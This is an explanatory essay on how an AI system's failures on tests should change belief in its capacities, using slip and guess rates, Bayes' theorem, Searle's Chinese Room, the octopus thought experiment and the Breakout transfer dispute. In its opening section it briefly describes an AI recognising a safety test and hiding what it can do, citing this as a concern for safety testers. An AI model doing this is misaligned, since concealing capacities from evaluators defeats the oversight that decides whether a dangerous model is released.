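# What an AI's failures show about its capacities: updating credence on negative behavioural evidence

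## Capacities, test results and degrees of belief

Researchers find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do mostly by setting it tasks, much as psychologists study animals and young children. From its successes and failures they infer capacities that nobody can observe directly, such as the ability to follow grammar, to reason by analogy or to deceive. A failure on such a task is negative behavioural evidence, and researchers often disagree about how far it should lower confidence that the system has the capacity. The disagreement has practical consequences. Rushing (2024) explains in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* that safety testers look for capacities such as deception so that developers can hold back a dangerous model. A tester who reads too much into a failure could clear a model that has the capacity.

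One disputed failure concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that such models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles. In one puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver has to work out what MNO becomes. The last letter moves two places along, so the answer is MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell then tried puzzles of this kind with the alphabet in a scrambled order, and the models did worse.

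Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did badly unless they could run a computer program. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) discuss the exchange in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* and think that trouble with counting could explain the drop. They add that people also have to keep track of positions, but can look back at the scrambled alphabet as they do.

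The two natural reactions to almost any failure by an AI are that it does not understand and that the test was unfair. Either may be correct in a given case. Judging between them takes a distinction from linguistics and a little probability theory.

### What a system can do and what it does

The distinction goes back to *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965), which separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on actual occasions. Fluent speakers make false starts and change their plan halfway through a sentence. Chomsky attributed this to limited memory, distraction, wandering attention and error, which he considered irrelevant to grammar. One of his examples is "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". Speakers avoid this sentence because it is clumsy. But the rules of English give it a meaning, just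 as they do when "up" comes straight after "called", so a listener who stumbles over it has not shown ignorance of English.

Performance is an imperfect guide to competence (or capacity, the more natural word for a machine). A student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the material, while another who knows it can panic and fail. Millière and Rathkopf use both students to criticize research on language models. They argue that people in the field readily suspect that a model got a good score through a shallow trick, but hardly ever suspect that a model with a bad score has the ability being tested. They attribute this to a reasonable wish not to credit machines with human qualities on thin evidence, but they regard the result as a bias of its own. Panic is an example of what they call an auxiliary factor, something other than the tested capacity that can cause a failure.

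Millière and Rathkopf avoid the question of whether it makes sense to speak of a machine's knowledge by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. That definition works, but "ideal conditions" is vague. If a system's defenders may treat every awkward feature of a test as less than ideal, no failure will ever count as evidence against the system. It is better to put a number, even a rough one, on how often a system that has the capacity would fail this particular test.

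### Two error rates and what follows from them

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. H is the claim that the system has the capacity, E is success on the test and ¬E is failure. The test's slip rate, s, is the probability that a system with the capacity fails, and its guess rate, g, is the probability that a system without the capacity passes.

| | Success (E) | Failure (¬E) |
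|---|---|---|
| System has the capacity (H) | 1 − s | s |
| System lacks the capacity (¬H) | g | 1 − g |

The panicking student's failure is a slip, while the cheating student's success counts as a guess, in a broad sense that also covers luck and memorised answers. Slips have many causes besides panic. Rushing mentions the worry that an AI might recognise a safety test and hide what it can do, which would also be a slip. High scores don't mean that slips have gone away. According to *The 99th Percentile Illusion in AI*, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose significantly from one generation of models to the next while consistency between runs barely improved.

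The effect of a result on a credence is easiest to see in odds. The odds on H are the credence in H divided by the credence in ¬H, so a credence of 50% is odds of 1 and a credence of 80% is odds of 4. Bayes' theorem gives the new credence in each hypothesis after a success:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(¬H | E) = P(E | ¬H) × P(¬H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E). What remains is the old odds multiplied by P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H), the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is if the capacity is present than if it is absent. The same steps work for a failure. With the entries from the table:

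- a success multiplies the odds by (1 − s) / g
- a failure multiplies the odds by s / (1 − g)

A failure therefore lowers the credence when its multiplier, s / (1 − g), is less than 1, or equivalently when s + g is less than 1. If s + g equals 1, the failure leaves the credence unchanged, and if s + g is greater than 1, the failure raises it. When guessing is rare, 1 − g is close to 1, so the multiplier is close to the slip rate, s. For most hard tests with open answers, people who disagree about what a failure means are therefore largely disagreeing about s.

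Three tests with invented numbers illustrate the range. In each case the tester starts from a credence of 50%.

| Illustrative test | s | g | Credence after success | Credence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair exam | 0.2 | 0.1 | 89% | 18% |
| Very hard problem | 0.9 | 0.001 | 99% | 47% |
| Misleading test | 0.7 | 0.4 | 43% | 54% |

On the fair exam, success multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.1, or 8, and failure multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. The very hard problem is like asking a mathematics student to prove a difficult theorem within an hour. Hardly anyone could do this without knowing the subject, so success is nearly conclusive and multiplies the odds by 100. Most people who know the subject would fail too, so failure lowers the credence by only three points.

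In a misleading test, a system without the capacity passes more often than one that has it, perhaps because a crude shortcut happens to give the expected answer while a real grasp of the problem leads to a wrong one. Failing such a test is therefore mild evidence for the capacity. For example, a child who says "goed" instead of "went" has made a mistake that only someone with a rule for the past tense is likely to make.

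The dispute over the scrambled alphabet is partly about the size of s. Lewis and Mitchell need s to be low, so that a model able to reason by analogy would usually have coped with the new order. Webb's group needs s to be high, so that a model that reasons well but counts badly would usually fail. Suppose, again only for illustration, that Webb's group is right, with s at 0.9 and g at 0.01. The failure then multiplies the odds by about 0.91. Failing an unfair test of this kind therefore slightly lowers the credence that the models can reason by analogy, and any support for that ability has to come from other evidence.

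### Why both outcomes have to count

Before the result is in, a tester can work out what her credence will be after a success and after a failure. The average of the two, weighted by how probable each outcome is, must equal the credence she has now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and Rushing uses it under the name of reflection. The proof is short. Either the system has the capacity and passes, or it has the capacity and fails, so P(H) is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. Writing each one as a conditional probability times the probability of the outcome gives:

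P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | ¬E) × P(¬E)

The rule holds for the fair exam. From a credence of 50%, the probability of a success is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.45, and the probability of a failure is 0.55. The credence is 8/9 after a success and 2/11 after a failure. The average of these credences, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.45 × 8/9 + 0.55 × 2/11 = 0.4 + 0.1, or 50%, which is the starting credence.

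So if a success would raise the credence, a failure must lower it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld described in 1631. A wicked life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good life, because witches were supposed to take care to seem virtuous. This reasoning is incoherent, because if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a wicked life must be evidence against it.

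The rule applies to both sides of the alphabet dispute. Anyone who would have taken a high score on the scrambled puzzles as evidence of general reasoning has to lower their credence at least a little when the score is low. Those who think the low score counts strongly against the models have to accept that a high one would have counted in the models' favour. Yudkowsky remarks that this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance. Someone who chooses a slip rate after seeing the result can explain away any low score.

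The two changes need not be the same size, however. On the very hard problem, a tester who starts at 50% expects a success only about 5% of the time. A success would raise her credence by 49 points, while a failure would lower it by less than three. The two changes balance when each is weighted by its probability.

If finding evidence would support a claim, failing to find it must count against the claim to some degree. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore literally false, but it is nearly true when the evidence would probably be missing either way. Palaeontologists long thought that the coelacanth, a large fish, had died out in the Cretaceous, since they knew of no later fossils. In 1938 someone caught a live one off South Africa. Few fish leave fossils and people find only some of those, so the gap in the record was weak evidence of extinction. Similarly,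 failing a test is weak evidence that a system lacks a capacity if most systems with that capacity would fail too. The saying is bad advice when capable systems would almost always pass.

### Independence, with two coins and a bell

When s + g equals 1, a system with the capacity and a system without it are equally likely to pass. H and E are then probabilistically independent, so learning E does not change the credence in H: P(H | E) = P(H).

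Whether two claims are independent can depend on what else one knows. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins out of sight, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. If one doesn't know whether the bell rang, learning how the second coin landed leaves the probability that the first landed heads at 1/2. Hearing the bell rules out two tails and leaves three equally likely possibilities. The first coin is heads in two of them, so the probability rises to 2/3. If one then learns that the second coin is tails, the first must be heads. If the second is heads, the probability for the first falls back to 1/2. The coins never affect each other, but the claims about how they landed become dependent once one knows the bell rang.

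Rushing needs this idea to state precisely a view he later attacks. On that view, a test result by itself does not change the credence in a capacity. The result matters only when combined with knowledge of some theoretical feature of the system (A), such as a link between its words and the things they refer to.

Further information can also remove a dependence. A student's mark on Monday helps predict her mark on Tuesday. But if we already know whether she has learned the material, and her luck on the two days is unconnected, Monday's mark does not help predict Tuesday's. The two marks are then conditionally independent given whether she has learned the material.

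A long list of failures may be strong evidence against a capacity or hardly any, depending on whether the failures have a common cause unrelated to the capacity. In the earlier example of the very hard problem, one failure lowers the credence from 50% to 47%. Ten failures that are conditionally independent, given either the presence or the absence of the capacity, multiply the odds by about 0.9 ten times and lower the credence to 26%. If instead one cause determines the outcome of all ten attempts, such as an answer format that the system cannot produce, the last nine failures add no evidence and the credence stays at 47%.

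### Estimating the rates for AI systems

All the rates so far are invented, and a real tester needs a source for them. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, begin with a software agent that has to reach a reward hidden behind a wall. To succeed, it must understand that the reward still exists when out of sight, remember which wall hides it, and find its way there. If the agent fails, a tester cannot tell from that failure alone which of the three abilities it lacked. But if the agent does well on other tasks that require difficult navigation or a good memory, it most likely failed because it does not understand that hidden things still exist. Burden and colleagues call this method triangulation.

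Their tool is the measurement layout, a statistical model that connects the demands of each task with a profile of the agent's ability levels, biases and noise. The researchers specify the demands beforehand, then use Bayes' theorem to infer the agent's probable profile from its successes and failures. They tried the method on 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents search a three-dimensional arena for a reward. They used 69 of the competition's tasks, which differed in the reward's size, distance and position. From each agent's results, the model estimated its navigation ability, its eyesight, any preference for left or right, and its noise.

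In the arena an agent needs to see the reward and reach it, so the model multiplies the probabilities of doing each and then allows for noise. If an agent has a 90% chance of handling the navigation in some task and a 30% chance of spotting the reward (again, invented figures), it succeeds 27% of the time, leaving noise aside. As a test of navigation, this task has a slip rate of 73% for that agent, and a failure is very weak evidence about its navigation. The slip rate depends on both the task and the system, so a test that is fair to one agent may be unfair to another with the same total score. Burden and colleagues found agents with similar overall results and clearly different profiles.

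*Beyond the high score* (2025) later extended the method to populations of several agents, to profile their prosocial abilities. It also explains how the method differs from item response theory, the family of models from which most of the formulas come. In item response theory, the statistician has to infer the difficulty of each question from the answers, whereas in a measurement layout the demands are part of the data, so a researcher can profile a single system without comparing it with many others.

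That advantage has a limit, which *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) makes explicit. The study kept 16 cognitive capabilities after screening them for reliability, combined those that placed similar demands on the same test items, and modelled success in terms of "capability minus demand". With results from only one agent, the model cannot distinguish an agent that is strong in some ability from a set of tasks in which that ability carries more weight. The weights have to come from other agents or from the researcher's assumptions. Burden and colleagues relied on assumptions, building their formulas from what they knew about the tasks, so their profiles are only as accurate as that knowledge.

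Applying the method to the scrambled alphabet would require some puzzles that vary the amount of counting while the analogy stays equally hard, and others that vary the difficulty of the analogy while the amount of counting stays the same. If scores depended on the amount of counting, Webb's group would have the better explanation. If scores fell as the analogies got harder, even when there was almost nothing to count, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation would be better.

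## The Chinese Room and the octopus: why some hold that behaviour cannot show understanding

Slip and guess rates are worth estimating only if behaviour provides some evidence about the capacity. Critics of AI have long argued that behaviour can't prove understanding, and some treat behaviour as irrelevant. Two stories about fluent conversation without understanding have shaped this debate.

### Two fluent correspondents

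In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, though he knows no Chinese. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with further rules that tell him which symbols to pass back out. The people outside regard the second batch as a story, the third as questions about it, and his symbols as the answers, but he doesn't know this. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them.

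A computer running a program also handles symbols by their shape, according to rules. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. He accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be thinking machines, and he allows that another machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

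A common objection is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Gilestro (2026) adds in *The Mimicry Trap* that no single neuron understands anything either. Searle's answer to the objection was that the man could memorise all the rules and do the work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still argue about this, but even if Searle is right, his conclusion is narrower than many people suppose.

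The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, tell a similar story about language models. They distinguish form, the visible or audible side of language, from meaning, which links form to something outside language, usually what the speaker intends to communicate. For them, understanding an utterance means working out that intention.

In the octopus thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends "Cool idea,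 great job!", a phrase B often used. A is satisfied because she reads a meaning into the reply. Later a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, but the octopus can't help.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. In their parallel case from programming, a model trained on vast amounts of Java code, but on nothing that shows what any program does when it runs, has to work out a program's output. They agree that this test seems unfair, which is their point, because the training data lack what the test requires.

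The two stories differ in one important way. Searle's room never makes a mistake, whereas the octopus eventually does.

### What a symptom can show

The claim that behaviour does not constitute or guarantee understanding is easy to confuse with the claim that behaviour is no evidence of understanding. A fever, for example, can be good evidence of malaria, though it is not the disease itself and does not prove that a patient has it. Many people with a fever have some other illness, and a few people with malaria have no fever. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of a clinic's malaria patients have a fever and 10% of its other patients do. If a patient has a 5% chance of malaria, a fever raises that chance to 32%, and a normal temperature lowers it to about 0.6%.

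Searle's room shows that the guess rate for fluent conversation is above zero, but one imaginary room cannot show that it is as high as 1 − s. Similarly, a patient can get a high reading without being ill by warming the thermometer on a lamp, but the thermometer would be useless only if healthy people produced high readings as often as sick ones.

A doctor who sees the patient holding the thermometer to the lamp will of course ignore the reading. Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, make the same point with a hidden puppeteer. Once we know that he is producing the lifelike movements, they no longer support the belief that the body is conscious. Knowing how a system works can therefore cancel the evidence from its behaviour, but only if the mechanism would have produced the same behaviour without the capacity. (The rule that Rushing calls the overattribution heuristic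 goes further and lets behaviour count only alongside theoretical knowledge of this kind.)

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, use two imaginary programs to distinguish what understanding consists in from what indicates it. Both programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of observations. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws but ignores air resistance. On one assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. Anyone who thinks understanding consists in performing well will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Those who think it consists in having the right internal structure will choose EQUATION and treat the scores as only indirect evidence of understanding.

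For them this assessment is misleading. If having the capacity means having the law inside, the slip rate is 0.24 and the guess rate is 0.83. These add up to more than 1, so a wrong answer to a randomly chosen question slightly favours EQUATION. A tester can fix this by asking about a time that is not in the table, which EQUATION will answer correctly and LOOK-UP will not. So behaviour can reveal an internal structure even to someone who denies that understanding consists in behaviour.

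The claim that behaviour is no evidence at all applies to failures as well as successes. By conservation of expected evidence, a critic who considers fluent conversation irrelevant can't cite a chatbot's blunders as evidence that it understands nothing.

### A prediction about bears and sums

Bender and Koller cite blunders as evidence, and they can do so consistently because they treat behaviour as relevant. They write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". People constantly find new things to talk about, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. On this view, the guess rate is high for small talk and close to zero for a sufficiently demanding task, so passing such a task would be strong evidence that the system grasps meaning.

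Bender and Koller tried two tasks on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In one, they typed in A's plea for help with the bear, and GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a more helpful prompt, in which a man called Robinson makes the plea and a survivalist starts to reply, and collected five random continuations. One advised Robinson to punch the bear and run to the store. Another told him to strap the sticks to his chest and run away. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die. They thought the answers were useless because GPT-2 did not know what the words meant.

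The other prompt was "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 continued it with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

This prediction failed within the year. GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, was at first trained only to predict text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that it correctly answered every two-digit addition in their test when the prompt included worked examples. It also correctly answered about 80% of the three-digit additions, although a search of the training data found fewer than 1% of those problems.

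Today's chatbots give the correct sum and sensible advice about bears. Some AI systems do far harder mathematics, and Gilestro cites a version of Google's Gemini that solved five of the six problems at an International Mathematical Olympiad. But these systems are a less direct test of the prediction, because their developers usually train them on more than raw text, such as people's ratings of their answers. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) left out models trained on human feedback for this reason. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some meaning from data that go beyond form, so GPT-3's sums are harder for them to explain than the successes of today's chatbots.

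A defender of the octopus argument can reply that with more text the octopus could learn the missing answers without learning what they mean. This is plausible for the bear attack, because people have written a great deal about surviving one, and an octopus that had overheard enough of it could send good advice to A without knowing what a bear is. Bender and Koller anticipate something like this, remarking that memorised replies might earn high scores on tests that don't demand perfection.

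Memorisation explains the sums less well, since most of the three-digit problems were not in the training data. Gilestro also points out that a model such as Llama 3.1 70B is 30 to 100 times smaller than its training text, so it cannot have stored all of it. It may still have memorised particular passages, and a program can compress text without understanding it, as ordinary file-compression software does. But a model that can add numbers it has never seen together has learned some general method from text.

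Whether this has taught it what numbers mean depends on whether arithmetic needs a link to anything outside language. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of class materials, asks where the argument about arithmetic might have gone wrong. Another question is whether an octopus that felt the tides could work out which words were about tides, and whether constants such as π might similarly help it interpret conversations about mathematics. A preference for simple theories would help it choose among the countless things the messages could be about. If the octopus could learn meanings this way, text contains more clues to meaning than Bender and Koller thought.

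The defender's reply is coherent, but it makes the theory less testable. Suppose a tester starts with 50% credence in the theory that form alone cannot give meaning, and that on the rival view, a text-only model has a 60% chance of failing at simple sums. The table compares a bold version of the theory, which predicts almost certain failure, with a cautious version, which holds that text often supplies the answers anyway. All the numbers are invented.

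| Version of the theory | Chance that the model fails | Credence after failure | Credence after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95% | 61% | 11% |
| Cautious | 70% | 54% | 43% |

The model's success counts much less against the cautious version, but a failure also gives it much less support. Someone who adopts this version after seeing GPT-3's sums also has to reduce the weight they gave to GPT-2's mistakes.

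Bender and Koller face the same choice over translation. They discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any examples of translations. They write that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. If it doesn't, bad translations would not have been strong evidence that a program lacked understanding.

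### Turing on failing the game

Alan Turing introduced the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he also considered what failing it would mean. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, reads passing the game as sufficient for thinking.

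Turing allowed that a machine might think and still fail his test. He considered the objection that the game is weighted too heavily against the machine. A man who tried to pass for a machine would do badly, he wrote, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing considered this a very strong objection, but he answered that it need not trouble us if some machine can nevertheless play the game well.

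The game has a high slip rate for any thinker that doesn't resemble a person, so failing it is weak evidence against thought, as with the very hard problem described earlier. Turing also had reason to expect a low guess rate, since in 1950 nobody knew how to build a thoughtless machine that could hold a conversation.

Language models have made it harder to assume a low guess rate, meaning a low chance that a machine passes Turing's test without thinking. In studies that Gilestro describes, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, and GPT-4.5, with a suitable prompt, passed the original version with three participants. Babic and Wilson argue that such results are weak evidence about consciousness, because developers train these systems to imitate human conversation. The argument also has some force for thinking, since a system built to imitate people is more likely to pass without thinking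 than the machines Turing knew. A pass therefore deserves less weight than he gave it, but how much less depends on how long and searching the questioning is. Turing's forecast for the year 2000 allowed only five minutes, and a longer, more searching conversation would be harder to get through by imitation alone.

### Equal evidence or an axiom

Psychologists credit infants and apes with capacities based on tests that machines can now take too. Trott and colleagues gave GPT-3 and human volunteers short stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while its owner is away. GPT-3 and the volunteers then completed a sentence about where the owner would look for the object or believed it was. GPT-3 was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the people who passed an attention check.

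Trott and colleagues describe two opposite ways to interpret GPT-3's success on a test of reasoning about beliefs. On the duck test view, evidence that counts for an infant or an ape should count equally for a machine, so GPT-3 has at least a weaker form of the ability. People who hold the other view, axiomatic rejection, deny from the start that a language model can have this ability, perhaps because it has no body or social life. They conclude from GPT-3's success only that the test is flawed. Trott and colleagues note that if axiomatic rejection is correct, no behavioural evidence could settle the dispute.

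Someone who rejects a capacity as an axiom gives it a credence of 0. Neither successes nor failures can change that credence, because odds of 0 stay at 0 whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them. Trott and colleagues cite both Searle and Bender and Koller for this view, but it fits Bender and Koller badly, since they predicted how a model without meaning would behave.

Gilestro proposes a test for whether a sceptic is presenting an axiom as a finding. The sceptic has to name in advance a result that would change their mind, and the same result has to count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. It is fair to ask for a prediction, but the demand for equal standards needs more care, because the weight of a result depends on how else it could have come about. Trott and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 learned from about 2,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard. It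 may therefore have picked up verbal patterns that make it more likely than a child to answer correctly about the same story without reasoning about beliefs.

We also know more about people before any test begins. Konigsberg notes that when someone reports a pain, we already know they have a nervous system and learned the word by being hurt. We can therefore reasonably give a machine's success less weight than a child's, as long as we give it some. Trott and colleagues mention a middle position, on which such tests are valid for people but not for language models. They themselves favour running many different kinds of experiment, since a verbal shortcut that works on one kind of story is unlikely to work on all of them.

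### From reasoning to experience

Behaviour is also better evidence of some capacities than of others. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mental states definable in undemanding terms, such as belief, desire and knowledge, from demanding ones such as conscious experience. On one undemanding account, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and has the right effects on what the system does. If a system behaves as though it has such states in many different situations, that is good evidence that it has them.

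Reasoning can be undemanding in this sense if it means only reliably drawing the conclusions that follow from premises. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a model completing the sentence "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". The model is predicting the next word, but here that is also a logic task, so its training in word prediction is no reason to deny that it learned to reason. Grzankowski and colleagues, however, list rational deliberation among the demanding capacities, along with imaginative creativity and moral agency, because these seem to require a more integrated mind. A model's success at logic problems is therefore stronger evidence that it can draw inferences than that it deliberates.

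Conscious experience is the hardest case. A language model may write that it feels sad, but its training text is full of people describing their feelings. Grzankowski and colleagues think this could plausibly be the whole explanation for such reports. A model trained on that text would probably produce them whether or not it felt anything. The guess rate is therefore about as high as 1 − s, and the reports barely change the credence.

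Babic and Wilson argue that failing every test would not establish that a system lacks consciousness, because each of us can directly observe only our own experience, and a very different kind of mind might show none of the signs we know. They are right about what failure can establish. But they head the passage "Absence of Consciousness' Evidence is Not Evidence of its Absence", which conservation of expected evidence rules out as a general principle. They accept that behaviour and anatomy support the belief that many animals are conscious, so an animal's lack of these signs must count at least slightly against its being conscious. They consider a chatbot's claim to have feelings almost worthless as evidence, so its denial must be almost worthless too.

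## The rule that only failures count

Some arguments about AI seem to count only failures as evidence. They dismiss a success because a trick might have produced it, but treat a failure as showing that the system never had the capacity. The rule is that success never raises credence in a capacity and failure always lowers it. Rushing considers this rule as a first attempt at stating what critics of behavioural testing believe, and cites a dispute that began with a video game.

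### A tunnel in Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, which disappear as the ball hits them. A good tactic is to dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball bounces around behind it. In 2015 DeepMind described a system that learned Breakout and many other Atari games from screen pixels, and often matched or beat human experts. According to a widely shared video, the system "realizes" after 240 minutes of training that tunnelling works best.

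The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, replied that the system had learned no such thing and did not understand what a tunnel or a wall is. His evidence came from transfer tests, which change a task slightly after training. A team at the company Vicarious had tested A3C, a more efficient successor to DeepMind's system, on altered versions of Breakout. It failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such systems only approximate breaking through walls, in a narrow range of situations for which they have trained heavily. (A3C was not the system in the video, so its failures are evidence about the earlier system only to the extent that the two learn in the same way.)

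Giving the tunnel little weight and the failures a lot is different from following the one-sided rule, because that rule is about the two possible results of the same test, and tunnelling in the original game and coping with a moved paddle are different tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system with a concept of a wall has a 90% chance of learning to tunnel and an 80% chance of coping with a moved paddle, while a system without the concept has chances of 80% and 5%. Someone who starts with 50% credence that a system has the concept should move to 53% on seeing it tunnel, and then to 19% on seeing it fail with the moved paddle. If it had coped with the moved paddle, the credence would have risen to 95%.

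Marcus's text fits this reading at least as well as it fits the rule. In a footnote he mentions that schema networks, Vicarious's alternative to deep learning, can handle several of the variations on Breakout, although apparently not as wide a range of games. He seems to count this in their favour, which would make little sense if passing a transfer test counted for nothing. The footnote isn't conclusive, because he never says that schema networks have a concept of a wall. But nothing he writes about Breakout commits him to the rule, and Rushing also doubts that the critics really hold it. The psychologist Tomer Ullman's claim that failures should outweigh successes is also weaker than the rule, since it lets successes count for something.

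### Why no test can work this way

The rule makes two demands:

P(H | E) ≤ P(H)

P(H | ¬E) < P(H)

If both results are possible, the rule makes the average of the two later credences, weighted by the probabilities of the results, lower than P(H). But conservation of expected evidence requires this average to equal P(H), so nobody can follow the rule consistently. In terms of the error rates, s + g would have to be both at least 1 and less than 1.

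Suppose a tester has 50% credence that an AI has some capacity, and thinks it equally likely to pass or fail a test. She plans to stay at 50% after a pass and drop to 30% after a failure, so she expects to end up at 40% on average. If 30% is the right credence after a failure, her present credences already imply that she should move to 70% after a pass, because the two possible results must average 50%. If she moved to 40% straight away, the rule would still apply, and she would expect to end up lower again. She can avoid this only at a credence of 0, which amounts to taking it as an axiom that the AI lacks the capacity.

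Rushing compares the rule to the reasoning of Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide*, who takes everything that happens as evidence that we live in the best of all possible worlds. The comparison fits best if successes also lower the critic's credence, perhaps because the critic sees them as signs of trickery. A critic who merely ignores successes is more like a gambler who believes he has found a bet he might win and cannot lose.

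In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum calls this kind of inquiry a no-lose investigation and argues that, apart from a few special cases, no correct theory of justification allows one. In his example, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, which must be true if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it isn't. The king knows that he will hear nothing against the rumour, so the stories can't support it either, even if they happen to be true. The one-sided critic also puts his conclusion at no risk, but he does so by controlling how he will interpret the evidence rather than what he will hear.

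### Reflection and its exceptions

Conservation of expected evidence follows from the laws of probability if a person updates on the test result as those laws require. The reflection principle is more general because it applies to any credences a person expects to have later, however she arrives at them. As van Fraassen states it, the principle requires her present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) illustrates this with a weather forecaster who, at six in the evening, announces a 50% chance of rain. He follows his training manual to revise the forecast overnight, and any data he could receive would take it below 20% by morning. Something is clearly wrong with his procedures, because 50% is outside the range of forecasts he could reach.

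A critic whose credence falls whether the AI succeeds or fails is in the same position as the forecaster. The tester who planned to end at either 50% or 30% only just satisfies van Fraassen's principle, because her present 50% is at the edge of that range. She violates a stricter version, discussed in Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* (2013), that requires her present credence to equal the average of her expected later ones.

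One defence of the stricter version uses bets. Suppose the tester will buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the system has the capacity, at whatever price matches her credence. She buys one for $50 and bets $10 that the system will fail, at even odds she considers fair. If it fails, she wins $10 but loses $20 on the ticket, which she can now sell for only $30. If it passes, she can sell the ticket for the $50 she paid, but she loses the $10 bet. Either way, she loses $10 through trades she considered fair.

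Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Huttegger treats it as a diagnosis, which reveals an inconsistency in how the tester plans to change her mind but not how to remove it. He also gives an argument that needs no bets. It measures the inaccuracy of a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. By the tester's own probabilities, a credence of 70% after a pass has an expected inaccuracy of 0.21, while staying at 50% has one of 0.25. Her plan to stay at 50% therefore has a higher expected inaccuracy than it needs to.

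Reflection has well-known exceptions. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would distort his judgement, so he had no reason to adopt in advance the beliefs it would give him. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes six kinds of case. In one, you know you will take a drug that will make you almost certain you can fly by flapping your arms. In another, you are eating spaghetti but know you will forget this and later remember only that you have it for dinner one night in ten. Your credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will then be 10%, but you should not lower it to 10% now. Briggs proposes that reflection applies only to people who are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence.

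These exceptions don't help a defender of the one-sided rule, because the tester will remember the result and hasn't been drugged. More importantly, people who violate reflection in these cases expect their later beliefs to be defective, whereas a defender of the rule recommends it as the right way to respond to evidence. Huttegger argues that nobody can violate reflection and also expect to form her later credences rationally.

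Another of Briggs's cases is closer to the worry behind the rule. You are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a coin has landed, and he is so eloquent that he can make you completely certain of it. A tester may fear that a fluent chatbot will affect her in the same way, since people readily see minds in machines. She is then right to distrust the confidence she will feel after a success. But she should lower her credence only to the level the success supports, which is still higher than where she started if the test is at all informative.

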